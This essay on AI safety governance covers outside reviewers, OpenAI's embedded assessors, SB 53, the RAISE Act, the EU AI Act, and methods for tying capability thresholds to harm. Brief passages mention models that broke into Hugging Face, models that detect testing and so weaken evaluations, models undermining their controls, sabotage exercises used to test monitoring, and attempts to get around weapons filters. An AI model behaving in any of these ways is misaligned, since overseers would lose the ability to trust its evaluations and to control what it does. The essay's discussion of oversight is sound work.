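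A reviewer can publicly say that a finding is wrong and can also criticize the category. METR did both in 2026. In its first review, it objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked AI that speeds up research without fully automating it, which was close to an objection to the category. In an updated review, METR (2026) wrote that it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines the update anticipated. So criticism can change what the company writes, but a reviewer can't reject a report or move a threshold. Anthropic calls the whole practice an experiment.

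### What the public doesn't get to see

Anthropic's reviewers are supposed to see everything in a Risk Report except what the company must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. The public sees less, and Anthropic lists legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as reasons for redaction, but says there may be others. Since July it has had to disclose each redaction and try to give a brief reason.

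METR's broader study of research speed is an example of these terms in practice. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny, and got free use of its models but no payment. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published study. METR could say that information had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

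Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a good safety reason if fast progress is dangerous, but a company protecting its lead would give the same reason. The redactions were a greater loss to the public than usual because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Second opinions are most useful on such evidence, and only METR and Anthropic could offer one.

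Anthropic also commissions an outside check of the policy about once a year. According to the policy, this review will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could find that a report came out a month late or that only 150 employees had read it, but not that the report or the threshold was wrong. Checking procedure is still worthwhile, since an external review does little good if the company skips it, but a company could pass every year while its models became more dangerous.

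### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI soon published four areas and seven principles for such work, including time to fix problems before publication. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

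Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mostly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

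Transluce's six-week project comes closest to the question of proxies, because its staff will examine whether OpenAI's tests capture deception and manipulation at all. If they don't, a good score means little. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also sets out the terms in unusual detail:

- OpenAI approves the individual assessors and decides on any request for more access.
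- Transluce takes no payment and controls what its report says, but OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information.
- Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which also receives the unredacted findings.
- Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

The last restriction is serious because one of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Under these terms, Transluce could have reported its findings on that model to the committee but not to the public.

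Apollo's terms instead let its staff publish what OpenAI employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In return, OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the program falls far short of what OpenAI promised. They seem to be right about the promise, since Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees but is glad the program exists, given that nobody was forcing OpenAI to start one. The bigger doubt is whether the assessors' findings will affect decisions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned in September that such evaluations "may not amount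 to much" if their findings carry little weight. The assessors can contest findings within an agreed scope, mostly about alignment and monitoring. They have no announced role in deciding what counts as High or Critical, and no announced power to hold back a model.

### What regulators can punish

Unlike invited reviewers, regulators can impose penalties. The three main laws for frontier models differ greatly in what they let a regulator contest.

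| Law | What a large developer must do | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Publish a framework, follow it, and report serious incidents | The state attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Much the same | The state attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
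| The EU's AI Act, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, for example by following the Code of Practice | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The two state laws mainly let an attorney general act when a company publishes no framework or breaks the one it has. California also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives the state some power to challenge companies' findings, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Under that rule, the state would find it very hard to punish Anthropic's claim in August that its progress had less than doubled, when one indicator implied 1.97 times. Neither law lets an attorney general object that a company's threshold is too high, although legislators settled part of the risk category themselves when they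 defined catastrophic risk.

The European Commission can go further. It can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Code also names the risks a company must consider, which is why several frameworks cover manipulation again. The Commission can therefore challenge a company's finding about a risk and, to a large extent, its choice of risk categories. But it has had these powers for only a few months, and it may hesitate to overrule a company that knows far more about the model.

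The penalties differ even more. Suppose a company has revenue of $50 billion a year. The largest European fine would be

0.03 × $50 billion = $1.5 billion

or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The company would earn back the Californian fine in about ten minutes. Bad publicity might cost it more than that, but the fine alone gives it little reason to delay a release.

### Auditors by December 31

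The White House accord adds a voluntary check with dates. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. (Later lists name SpaceX, xAI's parent.) Microsoft, which has its own framework, did not sign.

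Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31, the accord's first deadline. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

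The deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for the standards, which the companies will write themselves. There is no deadline for finishing an audit. Under these terms, an auditor can check whether a company follows its own standards, which is mostly paperwork, and can perhaps check some findings if the company allows it. The dates may still be useful, because a company that has hired nobody by January will have to explain why. OpenAI already presents its embedded assessors as part of meeting the accord, so at some companies the new auditors may not add much to the reviewers already there.

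The president also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The board would be a forum in Metcalf and colleagues' sense if it could demand evidence and order changes.

### The people who would be harmed

None of these arrangements gives a formal role to the people who would suffer the harm. People who live downstream of a proposed dam have much more say. In the United States, residents can comment on a draft impact statement, the agency has to respond, and people whom the project would harm can sue, though judges now defer more to the agency. In Europe, they can also contest the screening decision, which determines whether a project needs an assessment. Karoline Gruber, an Austrian landowner, wanted to challenge a decision that a retail park next door needed no assessment,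 but Austrian law didn't let neighbors do so. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that neighbors with enough of an interest must be able to challenge such a decision.

The equivalent in AI would be a right to challenge a company's finding that its model is below a threshold, which nobody outside the company has. Neither state law lets a private person sue over a breach of a framework, and neither company's policy provides a public comment period for new thresholds. SB 53 does protect certain employees who report serious dangers, which gives an engineer at an AI company more standing under the law than a parent whose child uses the product.

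Part of the difference is hard to avoid. The dam has identifiable neighbors, but an engineered epidemic could kill anyone, and courts usually require a plaintiff with a particular injury rather than a fear that everyone shares. An elected government is arguably the right representative for people facing such a risk. That argument is much weaker for harms that fall on a recognizable group, such as teenagers who confide in a chatbot or women whose photographs strangers alter. These people can often sue after they are harmed, and some have, but before a release they cannot force a company to respond to the complaint that it set no threshold for the harms they might suffer.

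### How open could such a review be?

AI companies have good reasons not to open these decisions to everyone. An attacker could use a detailed account of how a model failed a biological test to learn which steps are still difficult. Publishing how a company sped up its research could help competitors speed up theirs. Few people can judge the evidence, and a company that had to respond to thousands of comments might have its experts answering form letters. Some secrecy therefore makes the public safer, and a small group of trusted reviewers may find more problems than an open hearing would.

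These reasons apply mostly to findings. Outsiders don't need secret test results to argue about whether fifty deaths should count, whether emotional dependence deserves a threshold, or how many harmless users a company may report to the police to catch one attacker. Those are disputes about the category, and outsiders currently have the least formal influence over them. Technical difficulty is also a weaker objection than it seems, because outsiders can hire experts, as residents do when they can't check a groundwater model themselves.

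American biology laboratories have dealt with both problems for decades. National Institutes of Health guidelines require institutions that do federally funded genetic engineering to have a biosafety committee. At least two members, who need not be scientists, must represent the surrounding community and have no other tie to the institution. These committees have weaknesses, including members who defer to the researchers, and their meetings rarely involve secrets worth billions of dollars. But the community members see proposals before the work begins and have a vote. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework reserves such a seat.

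## Can thresholds be tied more closely to harms?

Even if outsiders could vote on an AI company's thresholds, those thresholds would still be proxies for harm. Researchers and companies have proposed several ways to tie them more closely to the harms, but most of these would make thresholds less useful in some respects.

### Starting from an acceptable level of risk

A company could decide how much harm is acceptable before deciding which capabilities are too dangerous. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call a limit on acceptable harm a risk threshold. It combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. US aviation rules, for instance, allow a failure that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. At that rate, a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year would average one such failure every 20 years.

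Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, describe three steps for deriving a capability threshold from such a limit. The company first sets the limit. It then builds a risk model, which maps the paths from a model's abilities to the harm. Finally, it uses the risk model to find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit without more safeguards. Staff would still test abilities, but they would know how much harm the threshold was supposed to prevent.

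Koessler and colleagues thought that AI companies' threat models in 2024 mostly covered whether a capability could lead to a disaster, not how likely that was. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too lax, but it can also make it too strict if attackers have no access to the model or society has improved its defenses.

This proposal mainly addresses proxies that don't track the harm, because the company has to write down how the proxy leads to the harm. It also helps with severity floors, because under the proposal ten accidents a year that kill 50 people each count the same as one that kills 500. It doesn't help with harms that nobody has modeled.

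The main difficulty is that estimates of harm, such as how many deaths a year a model would add through biological attacks, are very uncertain.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Added chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Deaths per successful attack | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

The middle values give

10 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 100 deaths a year

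The low values give 0.1 deaths and the high values 100,000. All three inputs are unlikely to be extreme at once, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each input and multiplies them, thousands of times over. If each range covers 90% of the plausible values, and the inputs are independent and spread evenly around the middle on a logarithmic scale, 90% of the results fall between about 2 and 5,400 deaths. The average is about 1,900, because a few combinations of high values pull it up. If the company's limit is 500 deaths a year, the model passes on the middle estimate but fails on the average, which is nearly four times the limit.

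The company can also work backward from the limit to a capability threshold:

500 ÷ (10 × 10,000) = 0.005

So a model would be too dangerous if it added half a percentage point to the chance of success. But that threshold rises to 50 percentage points with the low values for attempts and deaths, and falls to 0.005 with the high values. Even if the company could establish through better testing that the added chance was exactly 0.1%, the simulated range would still run from about 4 to 2,600 deaths because the other two inputs are uncertain.

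Three papers from December 2025 develop the method. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI. Experts then estimate how each input to the risk model would change if an AI model reached a given benchmark score. Most capability thresholds lack this link between capability and risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies a similar approach to cyberattacks and compares estimates by people with estimates by language models, though agreement between them would not show that either was right. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends treating experts' probabilities as starting points and updating them as evaluation results come in. Its most advanced kind of analysis shows how likely each level of harm is and how confident the analysts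 are. Cyberattacks are probably the best place to try these methods, because they happen often enough for the estimates to be compared with events.

Like other thresholds, a risk limit commits a company in advance. But Koessler and colleagues warn that it also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates, and with ranges this wide, an analyst could produce an estimate below the limit without making an identifiable mistake. They seem right to conclude that risk thresholds should inform companies' capability thresholds and decisions but not determine them, at least until the estimates improve.

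### Written arguments in place of lists

Anthropic's policy used to require a specific set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), once a model reached a certain capability. It defined ASL-3, the level for known chemical and biological weapons, in detail but left later levels largely undefined. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it kept capability thresholds but stopped listing the safeguards that future models would need, because it had found such lists "overly rigid". The policy now recommends that a developer whose model crosses a threshold make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely.

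Anthropic gave three reasons in its announcement. First, it had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but these results weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Slower studies didn't settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Second, Anthropic thought one company might be unable to build the safeguards for later levels alone. It cited a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Third, governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. The company could have defined the later levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine their purpose.

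Only the first of these reasons is about how well thresholds track harm. The others are about what Anthropic was able or willing to do by itself.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by GovAI, write that their first reaction was rather negative but that they became more positive. They agree that the old rules created a perverse incentive. A company has a reason not to admit that a model has crossed a threshold if admitting it means paying for very expensive safeguards or pausing. They also welcome the new Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause if it couldn't keep risk acceptable, and they think this makes it more likely to release a model that poses an unacceptable risk. This worries them less than it worries some other critics, because the old policy already had an escape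 clause that applied if competitors lacked similar safeguards. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing more in return.

The rewrite also shortened the list of harms. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological risks, along with its references to cyber operations, without explaining why. Even if a company analyzes the remaining harms more carefully, removals like these leave more harms without a category.

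Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) gives an example of such an argument. Its section on misaligned AI makes eight main claims and then lists its limitations. One claim is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behavior everywhere is "very unlikely". This conclusion is based on four supporting claims, each of which is only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

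Several pieces of weak evidence can legitimately support a strong conclusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of hidden misalignment start at 1 to 1 and that each of four independent pieces of evidence divides them by three. The odds fall to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2%. But if all four pieces share a blind spot, together they may be worth little more than one, which would leave the odds at about 1 to 3, or 25%. A model that can detect when it is being tested could create such a blind spot, and Anthropic lists this possibility as a limitation.

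Checking whether pieces of evidence are independent takes expertise and good access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, 2026) is a fairly light review of the August section on misalignment, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing.

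By contrast, Anthropic's staff could have found one of the breaches it reported in 2024 by checking dates. The company had finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. This breach had little to do with harm. Anthropic said that the extra days had improved the tests and that the short interval had pushed staff to test often rather than well, so it extended the interval to six months. Its old policy also required a safety margin that no one knew how to measure with confidence. Outsiders can check a list of requirements more easily than they can assess an argument, but they may learn only whether the company completed its procedures on time.

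Written arguments can correct for a poor proxy because a company can include any evidence that bears on the harm. But they also give the company more discretion in deciding whether it has met the standard. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment, and would prefer to solve this by having third parties judge the arguments of all the leading developers.

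Anthropic also publishes safety goals, and one in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* was to find ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program combined. The company says it achieved this on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. Such a goal is closer to the harm than a testing deadline is, because it concerns whether an attacker could get through. For now, though, Anthropic sets these goals and grades its own progress on them.

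### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

A company can also measure what happens after a release, through incident reports, studies of how people use the model, and scheduled comparisons with its predictions. This is the most promising way to find harms that have no category, or that consist of many events that each fall below the severity floor. OpenAI could estimate how many ChatGPT users showed signs of emotional reliance only because it looked at real conversations.

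Anthropic's policy requires a limited review of the past. Each Risk Report must discuss changes in safeguards since the previous report, missed goals, and whether certain earlier decisions to use models internally still look reasonable. It doesn't have to score earlier risk estimates.

Looking back can still change a risk estimate. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters, apparently the one that affected contractors' conversations. According to ai.rud.is, the company retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though still no higher than "low". No test before release would have led to that correction, because the model's abilities hadn't changed.

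Scoring would be fairly simple if companies replaced phrases such as "very low" with numbers. A company might forecast, with 90% confidence, that it will close between 5 and 20 accounts for attempted weapons work in the next six months. About nine out of ten such forecasts should come true. If only five did, the company's ranges would almost certainly be too narrow, since a well-calibrated forecaster would get five or fewer right in only about one of every 600 sets of ten.

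Experts' recent errors are a good reason to check forecasts against results. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI progress to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, while METR's estimate for Anthropic was about 2 times. But in the biology laboratory trial, the forecasters expected AI to help novices much more than it measurably did. Because the errors went in opposite directions, companies can't correct for them just by being more pessimistic. Anthropic gave METR its forecasts for a future model as part of the assessment. If Anthropic later published them alongside the results, outsiders could judge how much to trust its next forecasts.

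Forecasts of rare disasters are much harder to score, because it could take decades to tell one low rate from another. For these risks, companies can only score forecasts of intermediate outcomes, such as how many attackers get past a filter.

Monitoring can also intrude on users' privacy, and it doesn't work for models that people download and run themselves. Companies have as little incentive to pay for it as project developers have to pay for environmental follow-up. Except for near misses, monitoring detects harms only after someone has suffered them.

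### Fourteen measures of automated research

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and its effects. The measures include test scores, staff surveys, how researchers spend their time, and the share of research spending that goes on computing power. No single measure is reliable, but one may compensate for the weaknesses of another.

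The most useful part of the proposal may be its "oversight gap", the difference between how much checking AI's research work needs and how much it gets. Anthropic's threshold for the pace of progress doesn't measure this gap. Suppose AI speeds up a company's progress by half, while the share of AI-written code that a person reviews falls from 90% to 30%. The company would still be well below a threshold set at twice the original pace. Measuring defects in AI's work according to how carefully people had reviewed it might reveal the problem. So might an exercise in which staff instruct a model to sabotage experiments and count how often their monitoring catches it.

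Chan and colleagues also want companies to compare progress in safety research with progress in capabilities, which Anthropic's threshold doesn't do either.

METR's study of Anthropic shows both the value and the difficulty of using several measures. Staff polls and benchmark scores gave such different figures that either alone would have left a reader with a poor idea of what was happening, but someone still had to decide how much weight to give each.

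A formal rule could limit that discretion, but it would be tricky to write. Suppose each of 14 independent measures has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given quarter. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51

so a company that acted on any single alarm would do so about every other quarter, even if nothing was wrong. If it waited for three alarms at once, the chance of a false one would fall to about 3%. Real measures are not independent, though, and a company that waited for three could miss a danger that showed up in only one.

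Several measures are harder to game than one, which helps against Goodhart's law. They also take more work to collect, and Chan and colleagues think some are sensitive enough that companies should share them only with auditors or government officials. The measures that look most useful for judging oversight tend to take the most work. Counting researchers or calculating the share of spending on computing is fairly easy, while tracing defects back to the level of review takes more effort than any other oversight measure Chan and colleagues recommend to companies.

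### Asking the people affected

Metcalf and colleagues recommend involving affected people and several kinds of experts in deciding what to measure. In a group defining emotional dependence on a chatbot, an engineer might propose counting hours of use. A clinician could object that some lonely people use a chatbot for hours and are better off for it. A teenager might say the important question is whether someone has stopped talking to friends. The group could then look for a way to measure that, or at least know what counting hours leaves out.

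There is a particularly good case for public involvement in deciding how much risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues report that Britain's nuclear industry treats a risk of death to a member of the public as "broadly acceptable" below one in a million a year. For a plant with 50,000 neighbors, that limit would allow one death every 20 years:

50,000 × (1 ÷ 1,000,000) = 0.05 deaths a year

For ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, the same limit would allow 1,200 deaths every year. Some people would consider that outrageous, and others would point out that ChatGPT might save more lives than that. An expert in virology or software has no special authority to settle the question. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to set such limits, and say US nuclear regulators consulted the public when setting theirs.

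Participation mainly helps with missing categories and severity floors, which are largely disputes about which harms deserve attention. The Māori teams in New Zealand's environmental assessments show that it is feasible, but there is little evidence that it makes measures track harm better. Participation also takes time, and a company could choose participants who are likely to agree with it. People may struggle to describe a harm that nobody has experienced, such as a loss of control over AI.

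### What a closer measure costs

Measures closer to the harm often come later, or are vaguer or easier to dispute. The table lists four kinds of evidence, from the most distant from the harm to the closest. The most distant is the computing power used to train a model, which the EU's AI Act uses as a first filter. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

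| Evidence | When a company can have it | What people can still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Before training starts | Whether the model can do anything dangerous |
| Results of capability tests | Before release | Whether anyone would use the ability to do harm, and whether safeguards would stop them |
| An estimate of risk | Before release, after much more analysis | Nearly every input |
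| Harm observed after release | After people have suffered it | How much of it AI caused |

Koessler and colleagues suggest using computing power to identify the models that need a closer look, capability tests to trigger safeguards, and risk estimates to help decide where to set the capability threshold. This avoids having to choose a single best measure, but if the computing-power filter misses a dangerous small model, nobody might examine it.

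### The case for crude thresholds

A crude threshold can make a company build safeguards before anyone knows how large the risk is. Anthropic says its early policy had this effect. To comply with the ASL-3 standard, the company developed filters that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons.

The dates fit this account. In October 2024 Anthropic published plans for several layers of protection, including restricted access and real-time filters. About seven months later it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold, and it activated the safeguards. It still found the biological evidence ambiguous in February 2026. If it had waited for a good estimate of the risk, it might have released several more capable models without the filters.

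A simple rule is also easy for others to copy. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with frameworks of this kind by early 2026. A competitor can adapt a two-sentence threshold much more quickly than the 186-page August Risk Report.

This is the company's own account of its policy, and nobody knows what it would have built without the rule. Public pressure or fear of a scandal might have led to the same filters. Still, managers would plausibly assign engineers to a problem early if a launch depended on meeting a fixed requirement, and it is hard to see how a wide range of estimated deaths would have had the same effect.

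The policy was much easier to follow at ASL-3 than it would have been at higher levels. Anthropic describes the cost of the ASL-3 safeguards as reasonable. When it concluded that it might be unable to meet the requirements for higher levels on its own, it changed the policy before its models reached those levels. This is fairly good evidence that a crude threshold can lead a company to build affordable safeguards in time, but it gives little reason to expect that a company would accept a very large cost because of one.
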